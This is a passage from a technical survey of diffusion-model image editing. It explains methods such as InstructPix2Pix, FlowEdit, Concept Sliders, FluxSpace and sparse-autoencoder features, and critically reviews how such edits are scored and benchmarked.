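1. GPT-3 takes a caption and writes an instruction together with a caption for the edited picture.
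2. Stable Diffusion generates a picture for each caption, using Prompt-to-Prompt to keep the two alike.
3. A new diffusion model learns to produce the second picture from the first picture and the instruction.

Although all the training pictures are synthetic, the model also works on real photographs. It edits them in seconds, without inversion or a description of the original. Brooks and colleagues use two guidance strengths, one for the input image I and one for the instruction c:

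$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing, \varnothing) + s_I\big[\epsilon_\theta(I, \varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing, \varnothing)\big] + s_T\big[\epsilon_\theta(I, c) - \epsilon_\theta(I, \varnothing)\big]$$

Raising s_I keeps the result closer to the photograph, and raising s_T strengthens the requested change. The last bracket is again a difference between two predictions, but the model has learned during training what to preserve. A new instruction needs no further training, so the edit is zero-shot for the user, even though the model was trained on many other edits.

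The training data also limits the model, since it learns from pairs that Prompt-to-Prompt can produce. If Prompt-to-Prompt can't move an object, for example, the pairs will contain few good examples of moved objects. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) describes two early successors. MoEController has separate expert networks for local changes, complex local changes and style changes. FoI finds the region an instruction refers to and modifies attention to reduce interference between instructions.

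### FlowEdit: editing without inversion

Flow models predict a point's velocity along the path between image and noise. *FlowEdit* (2024) uses the pre-trained flow models FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 to edit photographs without inverting them or training on editing examples.

The edited image Z starts as the photograph X. The time t runs from high noise down to 0, and each step works as follows:

1. Mix the photograph with fresh noise N to get a noisy source image, and give the edited image the same noise:

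$$Z^{\text{src}} = (1-t)X + tN, \qquad Z^{\text{tar}} = Z + Z^{\text{src}} - X$$

2. Predict one velocity for the noisy source with the original prompt and one for the noisy target with the new prompt.
3. Move the edited image by the difference:

$$Z \leftarrow Z + \Delta t\,\big[V^{\text{tar}}(Z^{\text{tar}}) - V^{\text{src}}(Z^{\text{src}})\big]$$

Since t is falling, Δt is negative. If the velocity at a pixel is 0.5 for the source and 0.6 for the target, and t falls by 0.04, the pixel's value falls by 0.004. Pixels where the two velocities agree don't change. Every step uses the photograph itself, so there is no inversion error to correct.

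In practice, the two predictions also use different guidance strengths. With FLUX, the paper's main examples use 1.5 for the source and between 3.5 and 5.5 for the target. With Stable Diffusion 3, they use 3.5 for the source and 13.5 for the target. The stronger target guidance strengthens the edit, but it means that the two velocities would generally differ even if the prompts were identical. An editor can also stop using the velocity difference partway through and switch to ordinary denoising towards the new prompt, as one of the Stable Diffusion 3 examples does for the last 15 steps. This allows larger changes to the picture, but those steps no longer tie it to the photograph.

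### Recurring failures

Over-editing is the most common failure in these studies. Yesiltepe and colleagues show that both their method and competing methods can remove a man's beard when making his eyes blue, which they attribute to biases in CLIP. Attention maps can help locate unwanted changes. Hertz and colleagues used them to make a mask and restored the original pixels outside it, which preserved a cat's identity even when the inversion was poor. According to *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), FoI similarly reduces over-editing by controlling attention in irrelevant regions. Neither remedy prevents side effects inside the edited region, which may include the beard because it is close to the eyes.

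Removing something can be harder than adding it. The prompt "a face without glasses" still contains the word "glasses", which has its own key and value in cross-attention. An editor can avoid the negation by reducing the word's weight or by putting the glasses in the baseline prompt and subtracting them. But Wu, Liu and colleagues could not cleanly remove people from a street by mixing prompts. *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026) starts from null-text inversion and adds the three techniques named in its title, which suggests that changing the prompt is often not enough for removal.

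Changing the number of objects probably causes similar trouble for methods that preserve attention maps. Turning two cats into three requires a cat where the original map has none, so the constraint that keeps the first two cats in position also makes it harder to add the third.

Repeated edits can also make a person gradually less recognisable. If an editor inverts the output of one edit to start the next, the inversion errors accumulate. Mokady and colleagues' method reduces the problem when all the edits start from the original photograph, because the edits can share one inversion. Kim and colleagues average the noise predictions of several fine-tuned DiffusionCLIP models to change several attributes in a single pass. Neither approach helps an editor who wants to continue from an edited picture after discarding the original.

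Finally, words give only coarse control over the strength of an edit. Hertz and colleagues point out that it is hard to describe exactly how much snow a "snowy mountain" should have. Their re-weighting gives the editor a number to adjust, as do Wu and De la Torre's λ and the mixing weight between DiffusionCLIP's original and fine-tuned models. But because the network recomputes its predictions at every step, doubling the weight of "snowy" may not double the snow, and a value that works for one picture may not work for another.

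## Reusable sliders and sparse features in text-to-image models

Someone editing with prompts has to find the right wording and strength again for each picture. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) instead stores an edit such as "older" as a small change to the model's weights. The same change works on many pictures, and one number sets its strength, as α does in a GAN.

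### Concept Sliders: a direction in the weights

A slider is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights W₀:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha B A$$

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 4 columns and A 4 rows. Training adjusts only B and A, so the slider contains 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

To train an age slider, an editor supplies a target prompt c such as "person", a positive prompt c⁺ such as "old person" and a negative prompt c⁻ such as "young person". Given the target prompt, the adapted model learns to predict

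$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^-)\big]$$

where the original model supplies all three predictions and η sets the strength of the trained edit. *FreeSliders* (2025), which offers training-free sliders for images, audio and video, describes the loss as the mean squared error between the two sides. The formula is the one for contrastive prompts, but training stores the result in the weights, so the model needs no extra predictions when it makes the edit.

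A slider applies the same weights to every picture, but unlike a fixed shift in h-space, its effect can depend on what the picture contains. In the simplest case, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, so the slider changes the layer's output for an input x by α(aᵀx)b. If a = (1, 0), the output shifts by 2αb at the mouth, where the image features are (2, 0), and does not shift in the background, where they are (0, 3).

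A single pair of prompts can produce an entangled slider. When the researchers trained an age slider this way, it also changed people's apparent race or gender. They therefore listed concepts p to preserve, such as the names of races, and added each one to both prompts:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) + \eta \sum_{p}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, (c^+, p)) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, (c^-, p))\big]$$

Both prompts in each bracket now name the same race, so most of what the model associates with race should cancel. In a test on 2,500 images, this reduced the share of age edits that changed race or gender from 0.36 to 0.10. The share was 0.19 with the preserved concepts but without the low-rank constraint. As with InterFaceGAN's projection, someone has to think of the concepts to preserve in advance.

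The model runs without the slider for the first denoising steps, which settle the layout. Gandikota and colleagues compared the sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt on Stable Diffusion XL, using CLIP to measure how much closer each edit brought the picture to its description:

| Edit | Gain in CLIP score, Prompt-to-Prompt | Gain in CLIP score, slider | LPIPS, Prompt-to-Prompt | LPIPS, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
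| Age | 1.10 | 3.93 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 5.59 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 | 7.60 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

For age, hair and sky, the sliders made the requested change more strongly and altered the picture less. This is better evidence than a low LPIPS alone, which could result from weak edits.

Some changes are hard to put into words, so the researchers also trained sliders on pairs of pictures. The adapter learns to reproduce the "before" pictures at negative strength and the "after" pictures at positive strength. An eye-size slider increased eye area by 175%, close to the 184% increase in its training pairs. They also used StyleGAN3's style channels to generate such pairs and transferred controls for cheekbones and the distance between the eyes to Stable Diffusion.

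Sliders can also repair pictures. Raters judged the hands distorted in 62% of 150 ordinary pictures and in 22% of 150 made with a "fix hands" slider. They also found pictures made with a general "repair" slider more realistic in 80% of 250 pairs. However, FID improved when the researchers moved that slider in the opposite direction.

The approach has carried over to newer models. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains an adapter to switch the lights in a scene on and off, and extracts a direction in the model's velocity predictions by running the adapter at equal positive and negative strengths.

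### SliderSpace: PCA on CLIP embeddings

Concept Sliders requires a person to name each control or supply examples. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, find dozens of controls from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster":

1. Generate about 5,000 pictures for the prompt, and record the model's estimate of the final image at each denoising step.
2. Compute CLIP embeddings of these estimates and run PCA on them. The components are v₁, …, v_n.
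3. Train one adapter for each component, so that switching it on moves the picture's CLIP embedding along that component:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)\big)$$

Here Δφ_i is the change in the embedding caused by slider i.

SliderSpace therefore runs PCA in CLIP's space, not in the generator's latent space or internal features. In GANSpace, a principal component is itself an editing direction. The generator in SliderSpace has no input to which an editor could add a CLIP vector, so the component serves only as a target for the adapter, which makes the edit.

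The components reflect how the pictures vary as measured by CLIP, so a different encoder can give different sliders. For example, using a face-recognition network produced finer facial controls. *SliderSpace* is therefore only partly right to claim that the sliders emerge from the model's "intrinsic" structure, and it acknowledges that the encoder brings its own biases.

Second, the trained sliders need not be at right angles, even though their targets are. Suppose the targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sliders change the embedding along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Each slider has a cosine of 0.8 with its target, but the two sliders have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, so they do nearly the same thing. How distinct the sliders are depends on how far training reduces the loss.

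Finding 64 sliders takes less than two hours on one data-centre graphics card, about a quarter of the time needed for 64 Concept Sliders. The default is 40 sliders, each of rank one. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, name the sliders from before-and-after pictures.

Most of the tests measure variety. For art styles, SliderSpace compares pictures made with three random sliders switched on at a time to pictures made from 4,388 artists' names. Ten SliderSpace sliders matched the FID of 64 hand-specified Concept Sliders. In a user study, people found grids of SliderSpace pictures more diverse than grids made with the artists' names in 54% of comparisons, and more useful in 63%.

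Sliders also restored variety to a distilled model, which generates images in four steps but tends to produce similar ones. Its FID improved from 15.52 to 12.12, compared with 11.72 for the original model. These results are good evidence that the sliders cover much of the range of images the model can generate, but little evidence of disentanglement, since a slider that changes three attributes at once also adds variety.

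### NoiseCLR: directions that repel each other

Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, also looked for directions without naming them first, but they started from about 100 unlabelled pictures of one kind, such as faces. A direction d_k in their method is a learned embedding that takes the place of a prompt. Its effect on a noisy picture x_n is

$$e_{k,n} = \epsilon_\theta(x_n, d_k) - \epsilon_\theta(x_n, \varnothing)$$

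Training makes the effects of one direction similar across pictures, and the effects of different directions on the same picture dissimilar. For direction j, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\sum_{a \neq b} \exp\big(\text{sim}(e_{j,a},\, e_{j,b})/\tau\big)}{\sum_a \sum_{i \neq j} \exp\big(\text{sim}(e_{j,a},\, e_{i,a})/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ = 0.5. With two pictures and two directions, let the similarity be 0.9 within each direction and 0.1 between directions. The loss is then −(0.9 − 0.1)/0.5 = −1.6. If all the similarities were 0.5, it would be zero. Like Voynov and Babenko's method for GANs, NoiseCLR favours directions that are easy to tell apart, but it needs no separate network to identify them.

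The sampler makes an edit by adding a multiple of the direction's effect to the ordinary prediction. It can sum several edits, even for different objects, such as a person and a cat in one picture. Learning 100 face directions in Stable Diffusion took about seven hours, and each edit takes about five seconds.

Dalva and Yanardag used CLIP to re-score edits for five attributes. The "mustache" edit raised its own score by 48.9 points and changed no other by more than 13.2. The "child" edit raised its own score by 32.8 points but lowered the "Indian" score even more, by 37.7. Dalva and Yanardag attribute this to biases in Stable Diffusion, though CLIP's own biases could also affect the scores.

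Of four diffusion editors compared, NoiseCLR changed the image least, as measured by LPIPS, in edits to mustache, gender and race. For age, two of the other editors changed it less. Fifty participants rated NoiseCLR highest for edit quality and disentanglement, but its scores were only 2.65 and 3.05 out of 5.

### Editing without a bottleneck

Concept Sliders, SliderSpace and NoiseCLR change the weights or the prompt's embedding, so they don't depend on a U-Net's bottleneck. Methods that edit internal features need a new place to intervene in a diffusion transformer. Many recent transformers also join the text and image tokens in one sequence and update both in each block, whereas the cross-attention layers in the usual U-Net use the prompt's vectors without changing them.

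Shuai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Disentanglement in Diffusion Transformers Enables Precise Zero-shot Semantic Editing*, edited this joint sequence before it enters the transformer. For text, the direction is the difference between the embeddings of two descriptions that differ only in the attribute, such as a smile. Adding more of this direction gave a stronger smile. For images, they added noise to two pictures that differed mainly in whether the person wore a coat, and used the difference between the noisy pictures as the direction.

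Changing only the text or only the image tokens was not enough. Noise can erase attributes such as glasses, and the model then fills them in at random unless the prompt mentions them. Changing only the text failed to put a purple coat on a person without a coat, but the edit worked when the researchers also moved the image tokens towards a picture with the coat.

An editor normally has no picture of the finished edit, so Shuai and colleagues' full method uses the text to work out how the image tokens should change. They report that automatic scores and human judgements on a new benchmark support the method. But their broader claim, that moving along one direction leaves other attributes unchanged, rests largely on example pictures. The coat example also shows that one text direction may not produce the intended change.

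Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, in *FluxSpace*, intervene inside the transformer blocks of Flux, at the outputs of the attention layers. Each layer computes three outputs: l(c) for the original prompt, l(c_e) for an edit prompt such as "eyeglasses", and l(∅) for an empty prompt. FluxSpace removes from l(c_e) the part that points along l(∅) and adds the rest to the original output:

$$\hat{l} = l(c) + \lambda\left[l(c_e) - \frac{l(c_e)\cdot l(\varnothing)}{\|l(\varnothing)\|^2}\, l(\varnothing)\right]$$

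FluxSpace uses the same projection as InterFaceGAN, but removes the part of l(c_e) that lies along l(∅). For example, if l(∅) is (2, 0) and l(c_e) is (2.2, 0.6), the edit adds λ(0, 0.6). A mask limits the change to positions that respond strongly to the edit prompt. For style changes, FluxSpace also adjusts a summary vector of the prompt that scales and shifts features throughout the network. The method needs no training, but it computes a new direction for every picture and step, so only the edit prompt and the strength λ can be reused on other pictures.

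Dalva and colleagues compared five methods on 60 pictures. In the table, text match and similarity to the original are CLIP scores, and the last column is the average rating from 50 participants on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | Text match, glasses | Similarity, glasses | Text match, smile | Similarity, smile | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FluxSpace | 0.318 | 0.942 | 0.350 | 0.904 | 4.19 |
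| Concept Sliders on Flux | 0.288 | 0.836 | 0.362 | 0.827 | 3.34 |
| LEDITS++ | 0.372 | 0.864 | 0.363 | 0.866 | 3.04 |
| RF-Inversion | 0.305 | 0.935 | 0.344 | 0.883 | 2.91 |
| TurboEdit | 0.363 | 0.832 | 0.369 | 0.848 | 2.75 |

FluxSpace preserved the original best but matched the text less well than LEDITS++ and TurboEdit. A weaker edit would produce the same result. The user study is more convincing, because participants judged both whether the edit appeared and whether the person's features survived. Flux generated all these pictures. Real photographs still need inversion, and the inversion method FluxSpace borrows doesn't recover a photograph's code exactly.

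### SphereEdit: attributes as unit vectors

Konate, Hamidi and colleagues, in *SphereEdit*, returned to the noise predictions of a U-Net, Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each attribute, they take the difference between the predictions with and without its prompt and rescale it to length 1. All attributes then lie on a sphere, and two angles set the mixture of up to three:

$$\lambda_1 = \cos\theta, \qquad \lambda_2 = \sin\theta\cos\varphi, \qquad \lambda_3 = \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

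The squares of these weights always add up to 1, so strengthening one attribute weakens the others. Equal weights of 0.58 require θ ≈ 55° and φ = 45°. The paper reports using 90° for both angles in its experiments and describes this as activating every attribute. In the printed formula, however, those angles give weights of 0, 0 and 1, which would switch off the first two attributes. The experiments probably used different weights from the ones described.

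Attention maps show where each attribute applies. If two attributes overlap, such as a beard and a mouth, SphereEdit makes their directions orthogonal only within the overlap.

On 100 FFHQ faces, SphereEdit added glasses and a mustache with a structural similarity to the original of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for SEGA, the next best of four rivals. For eyebrows and lipstick, the scores were 0.68 compared with 0.60. SphereEdit's text-match scores were the best or within 0.002 of the best, so its higher similarity does not appear to come from weaker edits.

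Konate and colleagues also argue that opposite points on the sphere have opposite meanings, so that reversing "old" gives "young". Reversing a vector always makes it point the opposite way, but its effect on a picture has to be tested. Their evidence is a few example pictures, and they acknowledge that some attributes have no clear opposite. Reversing the vector for a disease in a medical scan, for example, might produce a healthy scan or one with a different disease.

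### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of searching for one direction at a time, a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature values z, most of which are zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

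ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of feature i, and adding it to the activations is an edit. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the feature values, which favours descriptions that use few features. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) instead enforces sparsity by keeping only the largest feature values in each batch.

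Unlike principal components, the directions can outnumber the coordinates and need not be at right angles. But the loss has no term for matching human concepts. Suppose (1, 0) stands for age and (0, 1) for glasses, and many faces have activations of (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary with one feature for each attribute describes these faces with values of 0.6 and 0.8, which add 1.4 to the second term of the loss. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) describes them equally well with a value of 1, which adds only 1. Because the two attributes so often occur together, training can favour an "older with glasses" feature that is active in many faces but matches neither concept.

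Even a feature with a clear meaning may be a poor control. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on diffusion transformers in *D-Scope*. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders and found that an autoencoder could reconstruct accurately even when many of its features went largely unused.

To find a feature for a request such as "red dress", D-Scope collects the 64 image patches that activate each feature most, each from a different picture. It averages their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, and picks the feature whose average best matches the text. It can also subtract the embedding of "dress" first, which makes it less likely to pick features that respond to dresses of any colour. An editor then adds the feature's decoder direction inside a mask around the dress.

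In 1,000 test cases, a single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a direction based on the activations of a finished target picture. That figure is for the best set-up, with the best edit strength chosen for each case. SigLIP 2 both selected the features and scored the results. Subtracting the generic description gave stronger edits but didn't consistently protect the rest of the picture. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the target without improving the target further.

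### CASL: aligning features with concepts

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, argue that picking the most active feature works better for words than for pictures, because a smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together. They add supervision in three stages:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the U-Net's bottleneck activations. Each position in the grid has 512 channels, which become 65,536 features. About 1% of the features are active on average, and the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the original.
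2. For each concept, use 1,000 real pictures to train a linear map from the features to a shift in the activations, Δh = W_Δz + b_Δ. The loss combines the directional CLIP loss with a penalty on changes to the picture.
3. Select the feature with the largest weights in W_Δ, multiply its value by an edit strength, and send only that feature through W_Δ. Add the resulting shift to the activations and see whether the concept changes in the picture.

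He and colleagues present the edit as a causal test of the feature's meaning rather than as an editing tool, and they introduce the Editing Precision Ratio to score it.

A successful edit shows that CASL has found a vector that adds smiles, but it doesn't prove that the feature itself represents smiles. The vector is a column of W_Δ, trained to produce the concept according to CLIP, rather than the feature's own decoder direction. The feature only controls how much of that vector each position receives, so it might represent something that merely helps to place the smile.

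A second test asked how well the selected features could identify a concept. The researchers trained an SVM on balanced sets of pictures, so guessing would give 50%:

| Concept | 1 feature | 4 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67% | 85% | 99% |
| Big nose | 68% | 74% | 82% |
| Young | 66% | 76% | 86% |
| No beard | 76% | 85% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 68% | 84% | 94% |

He and colleagues write that 16 features give more than 93% accuracy for every concept, but their results for "big nose" and "young" are well below that. Even the best single feature is far from a complete description of a concept, and misclassifies about a quarter to a third of the pictures. But using more features made the edits less precise.

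### Supervised and discovered controls

A supervised control has a name from the start, and the editor can specify what should stay the same. Concept Sliders shows this benefit most clearly, by reducing unwanted changes to race and gender. Unsupervised discovery can find styles that nobody thought to ask for, but someone has to name them afterwards. D-Scope falls between the two, since its autoencoders learn without labels and editors use text only to search for features.

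Discovered features are reusable only if they can be found again. *D-Scope* trains 150 autoencoders, one for each combination of two generators, five layers, three designs and five ways of preparing the input, so its comparison can't show whether a second run with a different random seed would learn the same features. This is worth testing because the seed strongly affected disentanglement in Locatello and colleagues' much smaller models. Until someone does, an editor who retrains an autoencoder should expect to search for the features again.

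## How edits are scored and what a successful edit shows

A good edit changes one property and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so scoring it takes at least two measurements. Each of the usual measures also gives good scores to some bad edits.

| Measure | What gives a good score | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | The target attribute's classifier score changes and other scores don't | It misses any property without a classifier |
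| LPIPS | The picture changes little | Doing nothing scores best, and turning a head counts as damage |
| Face-recognition similarity | The network still matches the person | It favours weak edits, ignores the background and is less reliable for turned heads |
| FID | The edited set resembles a reference set | If the reference is the unedited set, as in the ICA test, weak edits win |
| CLIP score | The picture fits the description | Green anywhere in the picture can help with "green lipstick" |
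| User preference | People like the result | The answer depends on the question, and a preference like the 59% for SeFa doesn't explain itself |
| Vision-language model | A model that reads pictures and text rates the edit highly | It can miss small visual defects |

When He and colleagues tested CASL, which links sparse features to named concepts, they also inverted photographs and reconstructed them without any edit. The reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.17 and a face-recognition similarity of 0.94. When the task was to add a smile, the best editor scored worse on both, at 0.24 and 0.57. Preservation scores therefore mean little unless another measure confirms that the requested change happened.

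### Scores that share a method's errors

A method trained with CLIP can inherit CLIP's mistakes, and a CLIP score will not reveal them. PPE is an extreme case because Xu and colleagues used CLIP at every stage. When StyleCLIP made eyes blue, CLIP's score for "blue eyes" rose by 0.49 and its score for "wide eyes" rose by 0.36. The scores alone cannot show whether the eyes became wider or CLIP partly confuses the two descriptions, but the example pictures do show wider eyes.

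Attribute classifiers can have a similar problem if they learned the same correlations as the generator. Suppose that in the training photographs, people with makeup often have long hair, and that a classifier computes

$$\text{makeup score} = 0.7 \times \text{makeup} + 0.3 \times \text{hair length}$$

An edit that adds one unit of makeup raises the score by 0.7. An edit that also lengthens the hair by one unit raises it by 1.0, so the entangled edit looks more successful. If nobody scores hair length, the side effect goes unnoticed.

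The direction can have the same bias. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) explains that if smiling and sex are correlated in the training data, the boundary fitted for smiling is biased. A step along the boundary's normal then changes both attributes.

### Comparing methods at unequal strength

A third fault is to compare a weak edit with a strong one. Take two imaginary methods for turning hair grey, with ageing as the side effect, and assume that both changes grow in proportion to edit strength:

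| | Change in grey hair | Change in age |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, default strength | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Method B, default strength | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Method A, three times the strength | 0.6 | 0.30 |

At the default settings, method A ages the face less and its output looks cleaner. When both methods make the hair equally grey, method B is clearly better.

Dividing the intended change by the side effect ranks the methods correctly here, giving 2.0 for A and 3.3 for B at any strength. But the ratio fails when side effects grow faster than the intended change. Suppose method C changes grey hair by 0.2 and age by 0.04, for a ratio of 5, and its side effect grows with the square of the strength. At three times the strength, the side effect is 0.36 and the ratio drops to 1.7, which moves C from first place to last.

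Xu and colleagues compared PPE with StyleCLIP at different edit strengths. For "grey hair", the intended change was 0.35 with PPE and 0.49 with StyleCLIP. The paper reports a side-effect ratio of 0.007 for PPE, but the ten side effects it lists imply 0.077, so the printed figure is probably an error. StyleCLIP's ratio was 0.34. The difference in strength is unlikely to explain this gap, because to match StyleCLIP's ratio at StyleCLIP's strength, PPE's average side effect would have to grow sixfold while its intended change grew by only 39%.

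### The Editing Precision Ratio

Few studies compare different families of method on the same photographs. One, by He and colleagues, compared CASL with five diffusion editors: Boundary Diffusion, Asyrp, Concept Sliders, MasaCtrl (which controls self-attention) and SwiftEdit (which makes text-guided edits in a single diffusion step).

To score them, He and colleagues introduced the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR). If f_t is a classifier's logit for the target attribute and f_1, …, f_L are its logits for the other attributes, then

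$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|f_t(x') - f_t(x)|}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\,|f_j(x') - f_j(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where x and x' are the photograph before and after the edit, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the target logit changes by 3 and the others by 1 on average, the EPR is 3. Because the formula uses absolute changes, removing a smile scores as well as adding one. Unlike Attribute Dependency, EPR doesn't divide each change by that logit's usual spread, so attributes with large logits count for more.

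He and colleagues edited 32 CelebA-HQ photographs per attribute and scored them with a ResNet18 classifier:

| Attribute | No edit | Boundary Diffusion | Asyrp | Concept Sliders | MasaCtrl | SwiftEdit | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 1.23 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 1.69 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
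| Beard | 0.76 | 1.17 | 1.74 | 0.92 | 2.06 | 1.26 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

CASL comes first in every row, but its lead is large only for smiling and is at most 0.13 for the other attributes. If the spreads reported with these scores are standard deviations across photographs, differences of 0.2 to 0.3 could easily arise by chance.

The ranking also depends on the classifier. He and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other networks, and a different method had the highest EPR for smiling, young and beard with all three. SwiftEdit scored highest for smiling each time, by 4.68 to 3.63 with one network. With that same network, unedited photographs scored 0.91 for "big nose", compared with 0.90 for CASL. He and colleagues conclude that EPR is useful only for comparing methods under one fixed classifier.

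Two other choices make the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers set CASL's edit strength mainly by eye. In their single-feature edits, CASL's EPR stayed nearly constant as strength increased, but the other methods' EPR may change with strength. Concept Sliders and MasaCtrl ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while CASL and Asyrp used models trained on faces, so some of the differences may come from the underlying models.

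### Benchmarks for text-guided editing

Newer benchmarks test complete editing systems on written instructions, usually with a vision-language model as the judge. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports scores on one of the most widely used, ImgEdit-Bench, and *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) includes a harder set of tasks, such as drawing the best path through a picture or marking the longest word:

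| Editor | ImgEdit-Bench | Edit-Compass, algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Edit-Thinking | 4.64 | not listed |
| JoyAI-Image-Edit | 4.57 | 1.06 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 4.37 | 3.35 |

JoyAI-Image-Edit beats Google's Nano Banana Pro on the first benchmark but fails almost completely on the second, so a high score on ordinary edits is evidently a poor predictor of performance on edits that require reasoning.

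The Boogu-Image paper also reports that people preferred Nano Banana Pro to Boogu-Image on a range of real editing tasks, although Nano Banana Pro scored lower on ImgEdit-Bench. The paper attributes this mismatch to the benchmark's judge, which checks whether the edit follows the instruction but overlooks subtle visual defects. This admission is convincing because it counts against the paper's own model.

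*Omni IIE Bench* (2026), however, reports correlations above 0.85 between its automatic rankings and those of four human annotators. The two findings are compatible because automatic scores can separate good editing models from bad ones and still rank the wrong one first. For example, a benchmark that swaps the top two of ten models but ranks the rest correctly still has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true order.

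To improve judging, *GEditBench v2* (2026) compares two edited pictures directly instead of rating each one on its own. Its judge is trained to assess whether the rest of the picture stayed consistent, and the benchmark includes 3,506 expert-labelled pairs for testing such judges.

*InEdit-Bench* (March 2026) tested edits that involve a sequence of logical steps. The best accuracy was 16.75%, and more than half of the models scored zero. The strongest models tested, GPT-Image-1 and the first Nano Banana, now have successors. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (October 2026) covers 21 editors, including GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Qwen-Image-3.0. In one column, every score is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests only nine test cases. If so, changing one judgement would move a score by 11 percentage points.

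### Selected directions and face data

These benchmarks cover many kinds of images, but they don't test whether a particular direction controls one attribute. Most evidence on that still comes from portraits, often edited with directions that researchers picked by hand.

Hand-picking directions can make a weak method look reliable. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 combinations of direction and layers on ten faces, and each combination works on half of all faces. About one combination will succeed on all ten by chance. Testing the chosen directions on new faces would show that they often fail, but many of the published examples come without such a test.

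The reliance on faces also limits which measures work on other pictures. He and colleagues could not compute EPR for churches or dogs because those pictures have no reliable attribute labels. Face recognition doesn't apply to them either, so only CLIP scores and LPIPS remained. On churches, CASL had the best CLIP score for only one of four edits, although it changed the pictures less than the other editors did.

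### Control and normal use

A successful edit shows that a direction can control an attribute. It doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it generates pictures normally. Imagine a generator in which two internal features affect smiling:

$$\text{smile} = a + 2b$$

In ordinary pictures, a varies between 0 and 1, while b is always 0. Adding 1 to b produces a broad smile, so b is an excellent editing direction. But every difference in smiling between ordinary pictures comes from a. Other experiments can tell the two features apart:

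| Experiment | Feature a | Feature b |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the feature | A smile appears | A broader smile appears |
| Compare smiling and unsmiling faces | The values differ | The values are the same |
| Fix the feature at its average | Smiles stop varying | Nothing changes |
| Copy the value from a smiling face to an unsmiling one | The smile carries over | Nothing changes |

Most editing studies report only the first experiment. Copying a value is a stricter test than adding an arbitrary amount, because it keeps the feature within its normal range. Fixing a feature can give a false negative if a second feature has the same effect.

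An edit can control a feature that the model doesn't normally use. For example, Kwon and colleagues trained a shift in h-space that turned faces into Neanderthals, although their model had learned from photographs of modern people and is unlikely to have regularly used a Neanderthal feature.

A trained direction needs a control trained the same way. Researchers could shuffle the labels, train a new direction on them and see whether it also produces convincing edits. For a direction found without training, a fair control is a random vector of the same length along which normal activations vary by a similar amount.

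CASL's edits also mainly show that the vector can control the concept, because He and colleagues trained it to do so. Their classification test is better evidence that the features are linked to normal generation, because it uses their values on unedited pictures. Suppressing the selected feature while the model generates smiling faces would test more directly whether the model uses it.

A classifier can also detect an attribute from activations that don't control it, as the failed edits in *Linear Probes Can Guide* suggest.

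### Auditing classifiers with edited pictures

Edited pictures can also reveal what a separate classifier responds to. This requires knowing exactly what changed in the picture, but not whether the generator normally uses the direction.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a smile detector. They fitted boundaries in a GAN's latent space, much as InterFaceGAN does, and measured how an edit along direction d changed the detector's score f:

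$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

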